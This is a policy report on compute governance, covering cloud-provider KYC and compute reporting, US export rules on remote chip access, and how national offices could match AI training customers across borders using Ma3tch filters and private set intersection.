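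Egan and Heim argued against a blanket ban because they thought it would cost American companies customers and push China to build its own capacity or find access elsewhere. They also thought rented compute was easier to control than exported chips. A provider can cut off a customer at any moment and always knows how much compute the customer has used, whereas a government can't get an exported chip back or see what it is doing. They proposed KYC checks, reports on high-risk customers, and a limit on how much compute companies on the American trade blacklist could rent. A new unit in the Commerce Department would run the scheme.

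Biden's Executive Order 14110 adopted part of this in October 2023. Under it, the Commerce Department proposed a rule in January 2024 that would have required American cloud companies to verify the identity of their foreign customers and report any who were training a large model that could help with malicious cyber activity. In 2024, Heim and colleagues used the plan as their main case study and recommended extending it to American customers, since a dangerous model could just as well come from one of them.

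President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. This did not automatically cancel the proposed rule, because it also relied on a 2021 order about foreign cyberattacks. But there is no public sign that Commerce has made the rule final. The proposal was the closest thing to a compute report in the American rules of that period.

In its last days in office, the Biden administration issued the Commerce Department's AI Diffusion Rule, which would have created a worldwide licensing system for AI chips. The department announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, and formally withdrew most of it in November 2026.

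### Export law and the rented chip

In 2009 the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls, concluded that providing computing capacity over a network was not an export. It reaffirmed this in 2014, according to a client alert from the law firm Wiley, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A data centre outside China could therefore rent chips to a Chinese company even if shipping the same chips to that company would have required a licence.

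The House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act in January 2026 by 369 votes to 22. The act would extend the bureau's authority to foreigners' remote use of controlled items, for example over the internet, according to Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs*. The bill also needs the Senate's approval, and its status there in late 2026 is unconfirmed.

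The Bureau of Industry and Security has meanwhile used its power to license chip exports. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), issued the same month, made it easier to sell China the Nvidia H200 and chips of similar or lower performance. The bureau used to presume that it would refuse such sales, but it now considers each application on its merits if the exporter meets a list of conditions.

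Two of those conditions concern remote users of the chips. The buyer must have rigorous KYC procedures to prevent unauthorised remote access. The applicant must also give the bureau a list of remote users who are in China, Macau, Russia, Iran, North Korea, Belarus, Cuba or Venezuela, or whose ultimate parent company has its headquarters there.

This gives a government the names of some compute customers, which the 2024 proposal did not achieve. But a company seeking a licence supplies the list before the chips are shipped, so the list identifies only the intended users, whereas a compute report would show who used the chips and how much.

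### The November 2026 rule on overseas data centres

The Bureau of Industry and Security went further in November with *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). Anyone who exports or transfers advanced AI chips now needs a licence if they know the chips will go into a data centre that rents a significant amount of compute to certain foreign companies. The rule covers companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in Macau or in a country under an American arms embargo. More than 20 countries are under such an embargo, including China, Iran and North Korea. The bureau already required a licence for chips going to companies from these countries, as Holland & Knight (2026) explained in June, and the new rule extends that restriction to chips they rent.

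The practical target is fairly clear. The Straits Times' *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026) reports that Chinese companies train AI models in data centres in countries such as Malaysia and Thailand. In Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the announcement of the rule, the bureau gives its aim as stopping companies from getting around existing restrictions through data centres in third countries. ("Super intelligence" is the American government's current official term for AI.)

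The threshold for "significant" is 12,000,000 units of total processing performance, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). A chip's total processing performance is its speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works with. One of Northfield's chips does 1,000 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so it scores 16,000, and 750 such chips reach the threshold.

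That is a low threshold by the standards of large training runs. At 40% utilisation, 750 of these chips would perform about 9.5 × 10²⁴ operations in a year, less than a tenth of 10²⁶. Unlike the threshold Egan and Heim proposed, this one measures how much computing power a customer has access to, regardless of how long the customer uses it. A data centre can therefore check it on the day it signs a contract, without estimating utilisation.

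The bureau anticipated that a data centre might split a customer between buildings, so sites count together if their operator has networked them to work as one, sharing resources and balancing the load. A customer could still rent 700 chips from each of several unconnected companies without those chips being counted together.

The rule also applies to operators that bought their chips before it existed. If a data centre in Thailand lawfully received chips to serve local customers and later started renting more than the threshold to a Chinese company, its operator would need a licence for those rentals.

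The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, the software that chooses which products or videos to show someone. Whether a customer needs a licence can therefore depend on what it computes. A shopping company and an AI developer may rent the same chips, so an operator that relies on the exemption has to trust the customer's description of its work or find a way to check it.

### Who has to report, and from when

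The new rule requires data centres, chip exporters and foreign chip factories to investigate their customers thoroughly, including any direct or indirect ownership from the listed countries. This is effectively a KYC duty, and it applies to companies outside the United States. An operator in Malaysia, for example, would have to find out who owned a customer registered in Dubai.

The duty to investigate does not by itself require regular reports. The bureau would learn about a customer when an operator applied for a licence, or when it looked into a suspected violation. The rule's summary does attach a reporting duty to another part of the rule, which requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil because of the risk of diversion. Companies with American headquarters or an American parent are exempt if certain reports are filed. Morrison Foerster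 notes that whoever exports or transfers the chips must file these reports. They would help the bureau track chips sent to, for example, an American company's data centre in Brazil, but they would cover the shipment rather than the data centre's customers.

The rule took effect on 19 November 2026, when the government published it, as the rule's text provides and Morrison Foerster confirms. Accounts differ partly because the rule has several dates. The bureau's press release is dated 15 November, while law firms and news reports give 16 November, when the bureau filed the rule for public inspection. Inquisitr's *Commerce closes loophole letting Chinese firms rent US AI chips* (2026) incorrectly reports that the rule would take effect in 90 days.

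Data centres that were already renting significant compute to the companies concerned before publication have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence if they want to continue, or they "face future export restrictions". Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, instead reports that the 90 days apply to companies with pending or ongoing chip sales, and that the data centres are in the embargoed countries. The rule covers data centres "wherever located" and applies according to where the customer or its parent has its headquarters. Some shipments already on their way have a separate 30-day exemption. The public can comment until 19 January 2027, so the details may still change.

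Data centres may also dispute how the bureau treats their earlier rentals to Chinese companies. Morrison Foerster calls some of the bureau's statements about the legality of those rentals "contestable". Operators had some reason to think the rentals were lawful, given the opinions of 2009 and 2014.

The bureau also threatens countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions and worse treatment under American export rules. Like FATF's grey list, these measures would penalize lax governments, but one government would decide on them alone.

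For a general limit on training, the largest omission is training by American developers inside the United States. The January and November rules govern who gets American chips abroad, so neither covers an American developer that rents 100,000 chips in Texas, however large its model.

### Duties on developers in Europe, California and China

The European Union does set a threshold for training runs, but it puts the duty on the developer. Under the AI Act of 2024, the EU presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of meeting that condition, or of learning that it will. It must also keep technical documents that include the amount of compute and the training time, and show them to the EU's AI Office on request. These duties have applied since August 2025. (The act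 calls the developer a "provider", which can confuse readers who have cloud companies in mind.)

Northfield's run of 4 × 10²⁵ operations would be four times the European threshold, so Northfield would have to notify the Commission if it meant to sell the model in the EU. The AI Act would not require the Irish data centre to report Northfield, so the Commission would depend on Northfield's own count. One obvious check would be to ask the data centre for the chip-hours.

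California's frontier AI law, which the governor signed in September 2025, works in much the same way but has a higher threshold of 10²⁶ operations. Developers of models above it must publish safety information and report serious incidents to the state. These duties again fall on the company that trains the model.

China's interim measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, apply to services offered to the public. Providers whose services can influence public opinion must complete a security assessment and make a filing with the authorities. The measures set no compute threshold and exempt companies that develop a model without offering it to the public in China, so they might cover a small public chatbot but not a very large model for internal use.

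China already has stricter identity requirements than the United States. Its Cybersecurity Law has required operators of many network services to check users' real names since 2017, and Chinese cloud companies ask their customers for proof of identity. A Chinese compute reporting office might find that much of the KYC information had already been collected. But a customer's name is only the first row of Northfield's record, and a duty to check names does not require anyone to add up the operations.

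### Developers that own their data centres

All of this depends on the provider having a customer. A developer that trains on its own chips signs no rental contract, pays no invoice and goes through no KYC check, so the usual sources of a compute record do not exist. Heim and colleagues mention Meta as a company that mainly uses its computing resources itself.

Under a definition that counts in-house supply as compute provision, the department that runs a company's data centre would keep the same records on the company's researchers as on outside customers. Egan and Heim suggested something similar and said it needed more research. The measurements would be easy enough, and possibly better than a cloud company's, because the owner can see everything on its own machines.

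Such records would have a different value as evidence. When Northfield rents chips in Ireland, two companies with separate interests each know how many it used, and the data centre's operator has sent a bill it may have to defend to an auditor. If a developer reports on itself, the same managers decide how big the run is and what the report will say about it. A similar problem arises when a bank's owners are the launderers, which is one reason governments send in supervisors instead of relying on reports alone.

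The duties in the EU and California reach these developers because they apply regardless of who owns the chips, but they also rely on the developer's honesty. Biden's order instead told companies to report any very large computing cluster they possessed, along with its location and computing power. The threshold was 10²⁰ operations a second, or about 100,000 chips like Northfield's. That duty ended when Trump revoked the order.

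American export controls developed in the opposite direction, covering chips delivered to a Chinese company long before they did much to restrict chips it rented. Records of chip sales could therefore fill part of the gap, since a developer that uses only its own chips still has to buy them from someone. Export licences and the new reports on shipments to the five countries would show some of these purchases, but not sales within the United States. For those, a government would have to ask the chipmakers. A sales record can't show what the chips have computed, but if a company had bought 100,000 of them and nobody had filed a report on their use, a compute reporting office would know which company to ask.

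## Matching customers across borders without exchanging full lists

An FIU can ask a foreign partner about a customer only if something suggests that the partner has information. Payments pointed the Chilean analyst to Portugal. If the furniture importer had also kept money in Estonia without ever moving it through Chile, the analyst would have had no reason to write to Estonia's FIU. Geelhoed and Hoving (2021), in *Enhanced Exchange of Information in Financial Investigations*, compare a search without such a lead to looking for a needle in a haystack. Writing to every country would take a long time and would tell dozens of offices that the importer was under investigation, when most had no need to know.

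### Three rentals below the threshold

Northfield Models, the invented company with 13,000 chips in Ireland, performed about 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP there. Suppose it also rents that much compute from each of two other providers, one in Canada and one in Japan, and that all three countries require a compute report at 10²⁶ FLOP.

| Who adds up the rentals | Total they see | Above 10²⁶? |
|---|---|---|
| Any one country | 4 × 10²⁵ | No |
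| Any two countries | 8 × 10²⁵ | No |
| All three | 1.2 × 10²⁶ | Yes |

*Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* (Seferis and Fist, 2026) compares this with splitting cash deposits to stay under a reporting limit. But someone who deposits $4,000 at each of three American banks leaves all the records in one country, and any bank that found the deposit odd would send a suspicious transaction report to the same FIU. Northfield's records are in three countries, and each provider sees an ordinary rental.

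A developer could run the parts one after another or at the same time. Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025) write in *Distributed and Decentralised Training* that newer training methods make running them at the same time significantly more feasible, but they are unsure how likely anyone is to try it.

If providers report only customers above 10²⁶, none of the three offices will have Northfield's name to compare. Matching would therefore need a second, lower threshold, above which a provider gives its own government a customer's name for comparison only.

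The more providers a developer could use, the lower this threshold must be. Seferis and Fist assume that fewer than ten cloud companies can host the training of a leading model. With ten, a threshold of 10²⁵ operations would be enough, because a developer that stayed below it at every provider would still total less than 10²⁶. However, 10²⁵ operations take only about 3,200 of Northfield's chips for 90 days, and more companies can probably supply 3,200 chips than 13,000. With 50 providers, the threshold would have to fall to 2 × 10²⁴ operations, or about 640 chips for 90 days, and the lists would include many irrelevant customers.

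The offices would also have to keep the names of past customers. If Northfield trained a model in Ireland, then Canada, then Japan, Ireland would need to keep it on the list for months after the company had left the country. Seferis and Fist assume that a developer wants to finish a model within about 18 months, since a slower one would fall behind its competitors, so 18 months is a reasonable minimum for keeping a name.

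### How a Ma3tch filter works

European FIUs have a tool called Ma3tch, developed by the Dutch justice ministry, for finding suspects they have in common. An FIU turns part of its database into a scrambled "filter" and sends it to a partner FIU over FIU.net, the EU's network. The partner can check its own names against the filter but cannot read a list of names from it.

Much of the public detail comes from Geelhoed and Hoving, who studied the same software on FCInet, a network for tax and financial-crime investigators that paid for their research. FCInet says it grew out of a 2015 meeting of tax-crime chiefs in Amsterdam. In Geelhoed and Hoving's simplified example, an Italian office has three suspects, and a British office wants to know whether Italy has a file on one of the British office's suspects.

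1. Italy chooses which records to include.
2. The software puts names and dates of birth into one format, with the same word order and no special characters.
3. It turns each record into seven numbers between 1 and 30 by a fixed recipe. One of the numbers, for instance, comes from multiplying the last two digits of the record. This scrambling is a simple form of hashing: the same record always gives the same result, but the result does not contain enough information to rebuild the record.
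4. It pools the numbers of all three suspects and marks them on a strip of 30 positions. Some numbers occur twice, so 17 positions end up marked, and nobody can tell which marks belong to which suspect.
5. Italy sends the strip to Britain.
6. Britain's software applies the same recipe to its own suspects. All of Luca Brasi's numbers fall on marked positions, which is a hit. One of Moe Greene's numbers is 18, which is unmarked, so there is no hit.

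If Britain gets a hit, it learns that Italy probably has a record on Brasi. Italy doesn't find out about the hit unless Britain follows up with an ordinary request. Britain may also learn why Italy is interested, because a hit in a filter of suspected VAT fraudsters connects Brasi with VAT fraud. Similarly, a hit in a filter of customers who rented more than 10²⁵ FLOP of compute would reveal roughly how much a company had rented.

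The sender decides who gets each filter and can replace or delete it. But in the version Geelhoed and Hoving describe, the software sets no expiry date, and a partner could still be using a filter more than a year old. Updates that infrequent would be too slow for a 90-day training run, so compute offices would need new filters at least every few weeks.

### Ten false hits in 10,000 names

A filter sometimes produces a hit by chance. In the Godfather example, seven different numbers picked at random would all land on marked positions about 1% of the time. Ma3tch lets the sender choose the error rate, and Geelhoed and Hoving give examples from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 7.

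At 1 in 1,000, or 0.1%, an FIU that tests 10,000 names against a partner's filter should expect about ten false hits:

10,000 × 0.001 = 10

If the partner has files on 40 of these people, 40 of the 50 hits are correct. If it has files on only two, only two of the 12 hits are correct. The FIU cannot tell which hits are correct without asking, so in the second case it would have to send 12 requests to find two people.

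The number of false hits grows with the number of partners. Testing the same 10,000 names against filters from the other 181 members in Egmont's 2024–2025 report would produce about 1,810 false hits. FIUs sent an average of about 163 requests each in all of 2024, so very few could follow up on that many.

The sender may still want some errors, because they protect the people on its list. With an error rate of 1 in 7, a hit is weak evidence that the sender has a file on the person matched, but there are also about 1,430 false hits for every 10,000 names checked.

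Some mistakes remain even with a lower error rate. Two people called Jan de Jong, a common Dutch name, may share a date of birth and be wrongly matched. The software will miss a suspect who uses an alias abroad, or whose name the two countries spell too differently for it to match.

### What is known about use and results

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/1640* (2024) requires member states to ensure that their FIUs can compare the data they make available on FIU.net with data from other FIUs and EU bodies on a hit or no-hit basis. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/1620* (2024), staff of AMLA, the EU's anti-money-laundering authority, can run comparisons for a joint analysis only if every participating FIU expressly agrees. After a hit, AMLA shares the underlying information only as far as whoever provided it allows.

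A rebuilt FIU.net went live on 3 February 2025. Global Government Fintech's *EU financial crime intelligence-sharing platform upgrade goes live* (2025) reports that the European Commission promised quicker exchange and "cross-matching" of information. Geelhoed and Hoving's account predates this version, which may work differently from the one they describe.

It is hard to say how much matching has achieved, because there are few public figures on hits or on cases that began with one. Geelhoed and Hoving call FIU.net a success, but they support this only by noting that an earlier EU directive encouraged FIUs to use it, which shows official approval but is little evidence that it helped catch criminals. When AMLA weighed the costs and benefits of its new message formats in 2026, it had no figures and decided that collecting them would burden FIUs too much.

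FIUs probably don't all benefit equally from matching. *Flattening the international* (Lagerwaard, 2020) found that some EU units filtered and sent data automatically while others selected every transaction by hand. The smallest unit had 13 employees and the largest 300. A unit that prepares its data by hand is likely to send smaller filters, less often, and its partners will then miss people it has on file.

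Outside the EU, matching is at an earlier stage. The Egmont Group was still developing its matching system for the Egmont Secure Web when it published its 2024–2025 annual report. In July 2025, the heads of FIUs endorsed improvements to the network for analysis across countries. But elsewhere in the report, Egmont writes only that it "may also work towards" joint analysis and matching, so its members may not have decided how much of either to do. There are no published results to judge the system by. FATF's *Information Sharing to Combat Illicit Finance* (2026) describes international information-sharing arrangements in general as still "an area of development for most jurisdictions".

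### A short list is easy to guess

No such filters exist for compute customers, but if they did, false hits would be a small problem. If Ireland had 200 customers above the lower threshold and tested them all against a Canadian filter with a 0.1% error rate, it would expect 0.2 false hits, or one for every five times it tested the full list. Companies also have registration numbers, which are easier to compare than people's names.

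The small number of customers creates a different problem. Few firms can rent thousands of chips, and a government could collect the names of most of them from news reports. Suppose it lists 300 candidates, 20 of which are in Canada's filter. It runs all 300 through the shared recipe and gets the 20 correct matches plus, on average, 0.3 false ones. It has then learned nearly all of Canada's list, including any foreign competitors of its own developers, without Canada knowing about the search.

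Sending a separate hash for each customer would be even less safe than sending a filter. A snooping government could hash its 300 guesses and look for identical results, without needing to reverse any hashes. Unlike with a filter, it would get no false hits.

For a related reason, people have disagreed about how private Ma3tch is. In 2013 Balboni and Macenaite argued that its filters were anonymous, because an outsider who obtained one could not identify the people in it. Geelhoed and Hoving reply that this overlooks the partners, who all have the algorithms and whose purpose is to identify people. Geelhoed and Hoving could not agree with each other on whether a filter contains personal data as soon as it is sent or only once there is a hit. For compute, the partners are clearly the greater worry, since a foreign government has more use for the customer list than a thief would.

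Canada could protect its customers by raising the error rate to 1 in 7. The 300 guesses would then produce the 20 correct hits and about 40 false ones, so only a third of the hits would be right. An honest office with 21 customers of its own would get about three false hits, few enough to check. A high error rate is therefore practical here because the lists are short, though it isn't for banks.

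But the protection might not last. If Canada scrambled the filter differently each month, a wrong guess would have only a 1 in 343 chance of producing a hit three months in a row, so the snooping government could wait and discard most of the false hits. If Canada scrambled every filter the same way, false hits would tend to repeat, but the government could still rule some out by checking which companies could afford a large training run.

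People who share data on cyberattacks use other partial remedies. hashlookup's *Private Search Set (PSS)* describes filters that add a secret key to the hashing, so only someone with the key can test a name. The filters can also carry a watermark that helps trace a leaked copy to the member that received it. Both are useful against outsiders, but a member government has the key and can still test guessed names.

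### Private set intersection

Private set intersection is a family of cryptographic methods that let two parties find the entries their lists share without revealing the others. With these methods, one office no longer has to send another a filter that the recipient can test alone. *Private Set Intersection* (2019) gives an example in which one party holds a, b, c and d, and the other holds a, c, e, f, g and h. The answer is a and c. The first party does not learn that e, f, g and h are on the other list, and the second does not learn about b and d.

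One common design works a little like putting two padlocks on a box. Ireland chooses a secret number *r* and Canada chooses a secret number *s*. Both turn each company's registration number *x* into a large number *h(x)* with the same public hash, and then:

1. Ireland raises each of its numbers to the power *r* and sends Canada the results.
2. Canada raises them to the power *s* and returns them in the same order. It also sends its own numbers, raised to the power *s*.
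3. Ireland raises Canada's numbers to the power *r* and looks for values that appear in both sets.

The comparison works because the order of the powers makes no difference:

(*h(x)*ʳ)ˢ = (*h(x)*ˢ)ʳ

If Northfield is on both lists under the same registration number, it gives the same final value on both sides. Canada's other customers remain locked, because Ireland does not have *s*. (The offices do the calculation with remainders after division by a very large prime number, which makes it impractical to work backwards to the secret numbers.)

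The main advantage over comparing hashes is that Ireland cannot test a guess without Canada's help. Canada sees how many entries Ireland submits and how often, and it can refuse a list of 300 entries from a country that hosts only 20 large customers. The comparison is also exact for practical purposes, so it produces no deliberate false hits to follow up.

*CommonSense* (2025) points out that the method needs much more communication than an ordinary comparison of two lists. This could be a burden for FIUs with millions of names but would hardly matter for a few hundred companies.

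A network would have more than two members, and the obvious way to extend two-party matching to all of them would miss some shared customers. *Multi-Party Private Set Intersection* (2020) describes a method by which one party finds the entries that appear on every list. If Northfield were on only three of 20 lists, this method would not find it.

The offices could compare lists in pairs instead, which takes 190 comparisons for 20 members. Ireland would get one hit with Canada and another with Japan, request the amounts from both, and calculate a total of 1.2 × 10²⁶. It would have to wait for both answers before deciding, because the total with either partner alone is below the limit.

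### Guesses hidden among real customers

Private set intersection does not check whether an entry is genuine. The 2020 method assumes that the parties answer truthfully, but a government might not. It could add 30 guessed names to a list of 50 real customers and learn which of the 30 rent chips in Canada. The longer list would still look plausible to Canada.

One remedy is to require the provider to digitally sign every entry, so that an office can't invent a customer. This works if providers are independent of their governments. A state that owns a cloud company, or can give it orders, could get the signatures it wanted.

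Another approach is to let a neutral broker see the matches first. The CyberPeace Institute's *A private knowledge discovery platform for non-governmental organizations* describes such an arrangement for charities that share signs of cyberattacks. Each charity learns which of its own entries matched, but not which other charity has them. The institute sees the matches and can follow them up with the charities concerned.

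A compute broker could go further by adding up each customer's rentals and telling governments about the customer only if the total passed 10²⁶ operations. Most guesses would then return nothing. But the broker would know which large developers rent in several countries, which would make it an obvious target for spies.

### Three companies with one owner

All these methods work only if Northfield uses the same identity everywhere. If it rents through Northfield Models in Ireland, Aspen Compute in Canada and Kita Research in Japan, each with its own registration number, even a perfect comparison returns no match.

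Seferis and Fist suggest that providers protect privacy by reporting customer identifiers instead of legal names. That would work only if all three providers gave the same identifier to companies with the same owner, which would require good ownership checks. Seferis and Fist conclude that detecting split runs is probably feasible and that the main challenge is getting jurisdictions to coordinate. Their conclusion depends on KYC checks working, and the record of banks and company-formation agents gives some reason to doubt that they would.

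The offices could also compare other details, such as directors' names and dates of birth, or the bank account used to pay the invoices. Ma3tch filters can already include bank accounts and addresses. If one account was used to pay for all three rentals, it would connect the companies. Addresses are less reliable, because a company-formation agent may register hundreds of unrelated companies at its own office. A developer could also avoid a match on bank accounts by opening a separate one for each company.

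Providers might notice connections that customer records don't show. Kryś and colleagues suggest monitoring how much data a group of chips exchanges with the outside world, and with which internet addresses. They expect this to be difficult unless cloud providers share information, and think developers could probably disguise the pattern.

It would be easier to catch a developer that rented from the same cloud company in all three countries. Heim and colleagues consider this relatively straightforward, since the company can see all its own data centres. EU rules already require a banking group to share suspicious transaction reports between its branches, as Transparency International EU's *FIUs EU institutional framework* (2026) explains. A similar rule could require a cloud company to add up each customer's rentals worldwide. When a customer uses several providers, Heim and colleagues want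 the providers to exchange information privately, but they warn that sharing details of clients' training runs could expose commercial secrets and break competition law.

### When a customer is missing from the list

A comparison also fails if either list is incomplete. Japan's provider might have forgotten to report Kita Research, or Japan's government might have removed a developer it wanted to protect. In either case, Ireland would see no hit, just as if the company had never rented a chip in Japan.

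The offices could make tampering riskier by exchanging a single hash of each full list, with a random number added, before they compared anything. If an office later showed inspectors a different version of its list, the hash would not match. Finding a customer that was missing from the original list would require other evidence, such as the provider's invoices or electricity bills.

*Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) recommends sources of such evidence including chip tracking, forensic accounting, whistleblowers and the registration of large clusters. As with records of chip sales, a large Japanese cluster with no matching customer on Japan's list would give Ireland a reason to ask about it.

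## How a network for exchanging compute reports could work

No country has a compute reporting office yet. If Irish officials wanted information about a large cluster in Japan, they would have no counterpart to contact and no agreed format for the request. Since 2023, though, researchers have proposed many of the parts a network would need.

### Who would receive reports under existing proposals

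*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) uses FATF as one of its models, along with the international bodies for aviation and shipping. It proposes an International AI Organization that would certify countries instead of companies. To be certified, a country would need laws that met the international standard and a regulator able to enforce them. Assessors would probably grade the results, much as FATF grades its 11 outcomes. The standard could require a licence for every data centre with more than about 1,000 AI chips. The operator would have to account for the chips it bought, turn away unlicensed developers, and report customers who were training the most capable general-purpose models.

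Those reports would go to the national regulator. Trager and colleagues left oversight of leading developers to their home governments because inspectors from an international body might learn technical secrets and spread them. They also expected the reports to help regulators notice a developer that was splitting its training between providers. But if the providers are in different countries, one regulator would have to share its reports with the other.

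Heim and colleagues came closest to proposing such a network. They expected trouble if the United States made its cloud companies report on European customers, since the EU's top court had already struck down two agreements on sending Europeans' data to America. They suggested that an American provider could instead report a customer from an allied country to that country's government. The United States could make this conditional on "some level of information exchange" with the ally. They left the details to further research.

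*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a more ambitious plan, a "Compute Pause Button" that would let governments halt very large training runs. Cloud companies would check their customers and report suspicious activity to oversight bodies, while chipmakers would report production and sales to a global registry. States would also share information about chip exports, such as licences they had denied, as members of the Wassenaar Arrangement already do for weapons and other sensitive goods.

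*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes much stricter controls. A coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. Ten chips like Northfield's could exceed 10²² FLOP in a month. A threshold that low would cover far too many customers for a few analysts to handle by exchanging letters. The plan relies mainly on finding the chips, gathering them in monitored buildings and checking what they do.

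| Proposal | Who receives information on customers | What passes between states |
|---|---|---|
| Egan and Heim | The US government, for high-risk customers | Information on risks and good practice, through a body like FATF |
| Heim and colleagues | The US government, or an ally's government for its own companies | Some information exchange, on terms still to be settled |
| Trager and colleagues | National regulators | Evidence of how each country regulates, sent to the certifying body |
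| Al Ramiah and colleagues | National or international oversight bodies | Information on chip exports, such as denied licences |
| Scher and colleagues | The coalition's authorities | Information on chips and their use, under a central technical body |

Most of this work focuses more on chips than on customers. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international AI agreements. Seven include a registry of chip locations and five include reports on compute use, but only two include KYC checks by compute providers.

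*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) covers ways to locate compute and confirm that known compute is not being used for a large training run. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes an approach in which a government would show that all its large-scale compute was being used for permitted work. Provider records could supply part of that evidence. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates billing records as usable today, but notes that each provider's records cover only that provider and leave out chips that companies run for themselves.

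Several other proposals borrow FATF's peer reviews instead of the exchange between FIUs. SCSP, an American think tank on technology and national security, suggested that countries review each other's AI regulators, with market consequences for those that fall short. Microsoft's *Global Governance* (2024) studied FATF and several other institutions and concluded that identifying which of their functions AI needs matters more than choosing which institution to copy. The function missing for compute reports is fairly narrow, and a national office that can send and receive them would provide it.

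### Where to put the office

Heim and colleagues favoured putting AI oversight in the US Commerce Department, partly because this would bring industry policy and risk management together. That makes sense for domestic regulation but is a drawback for exchanging reports, because a foreign government would be sending details of its developers to a department whose job includes helping their American competitors.

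A security agency would be better at keeping secrets, but partners would probably assume that whatever they sent would end up in its intelligence files. Giving such an agency a role is plausible. A Senate bill described in King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* would require developers to give the National Security Agency, which intercepts foreign communications for the United States, access to their most advanced models. The bill does not cover customer records, but if the same agency also ran the compute reporting office, it could expect few spontaneous disclosures from abroad.

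The law firm also mentions reports that the US Treasury secretary has discussed a model based on FINRA, the private body that oversees American brokers. An industry body could hire engineers more easily than a ministry could, but its members would include competitors of the companies covered by the compute reports.

The existing FIU is a reasonable candidate. Its staff already handle confidential reports and understand prior consent, and it may be able to see who paid for the chips. It would need a few people who understand data centres, and new legal powers, because its present ones cover financial crime. For a country with one or two large providers, using the FIU would probably be the cheapest arrangement.

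Wherever the office sits, it would need its own database and a head whom ministers could not dismiss for refusing to hand over a report. Countries too small for an office of their own could share one. Trager and colleagues suggested a similar arrangement for regulation, in which an international organisation would monitor companies at a state's request and the state would impose any penalties.

### What the office would send, and for what use

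Egan and Heim listed what a provider might collect about a large customer. The list includes proof of incorporation, a registration number, the directors, and everyone who owns at least 25% of the company or substantially controls it. The provider would also record these people's dates of birth, nationalities and home addresses. The customer would describe the general purpose of the rental and name anyone it sublet the chips to.

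Very little of this information has to leave the country at first. The first notice could contain the customer's name and registration number, its ultimate parent company, the dates of the contract, and a broad range for the amount of compute, such as 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ FLOP. A competitor who saw the notice would learn little about the developer's plans. If the receiving office wanted exact chip-hours or the owners' personal details, it would have to ask and give a reason.

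However, ranges give only an imprecise total. Two rentals in the range above could total anywhere from 2 × 10²⁵ to 2 × 10²⁶, so the office would still have to ask for the exact figures to know whether the customer had passed a limit of 10²⁶. Better technology may eventually ease this problem. Harack (2026) argues in *AI Verification* that new tools could make AI rules credible without forcing states or companies to reveal their secrets.

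The office could send the notice when a customer signed a contract, because the contract shows how many chips the customer has reserved and for how long. It would send another if the customer greatly increased its order. It could also make a spontaneous disclosure about a customer that looked suspicious, but members would first have to agree on what "suspicious" meant. Egan and Heim's profile of a high-risk customer includes strong links to a "country of concern", which might itself be a member of the network. The profile also includes unclear funding and requests for far more compute than today's leading models need, and members would find these two signs easier to agree on.

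By joining, members would consent to the use of their notices to check customers against the agreed training limit. Any other use would need the sender's prior consent. This rule would matter most for export controls. If American officials could use an Irish notice to decide which companies to cut off from chips, Ireland might lose a large customer because it had reported honestly, and might then be slower to send its next notice.

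### One customer in three countries

An invented developer called Larch can illustrate how the Egmont method, in which one office asks and another answers, would work for compute reports. Larch has a parent company in Switzerland and rents 20,000 chips in Ireland and 15,000 in Canada for the same 90 days. If the chips are like Northfield's and also reach 40% of their peak speed, they perform about 6.2 × 10²⁵ operations in Ireland and 4.7 × 10²⁵ in Canada. The total of 1.09 × 10²⁶ is just above the limit of 10²⁶. Providers in all three countries must report any rental above 10²⁵ operations.

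| Message | What it contains | What the sender withholds | Where the chain can stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irish provider to Irish office | Larch's identity, its Swiss parent, 20,000 chips for 90 days | Larch's code and data, which the provider has not seen | The provider never asks who owns Larch |
| Irish office to Swiss office | Company names, registration numbers, the range of compute, the reason for asking | Exact number of chips, price, declared purpose | Nothing about Larch makes the Irish office curious |
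| Swiss office to Irish office | The parent's owners, and the fact that it has paid a Canadian cloud company | Amounts paid, the parent's tax file | Swiss law gives the office no access to payment records |
| Irish office to Canadian office | Larch's registration number, the dates, the range of compute in Ireland | The owners' names, which came from Switzerland | The Swiss office refuses to let Ireland mention the payment |
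| Canadian office to Irish office | 15,000 chips for the same 90 days | The contract and the price | Larch rents in Canada under another company's name |

Without the payment that the Swiss office found, the Irish office would have had no more reason to write to Canada than to any other country with a large data centre. Meanwhile, the Canadian office has a report on Larch in its files but does not know that anyone is looking for it.

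The method is also slow. If the Irish office wrote to Switzerland on the first day of the rental, and the two partners each took the 30 business days in Egmont's target, the Canadian answer would arrive after 12 weeks, on day 84 of a 90-day run. Any time the Swiss office took to consider consent would add to the delay.

Even then, the Irish office would know only that Larch had used enough compute to break the limit. Larch might have trained one model across both sites or two smaller ones. To find out, a regulator would have to question Larch, and the Irish office would need consent from Switzerland and Canada before sharing their information with that regulator.

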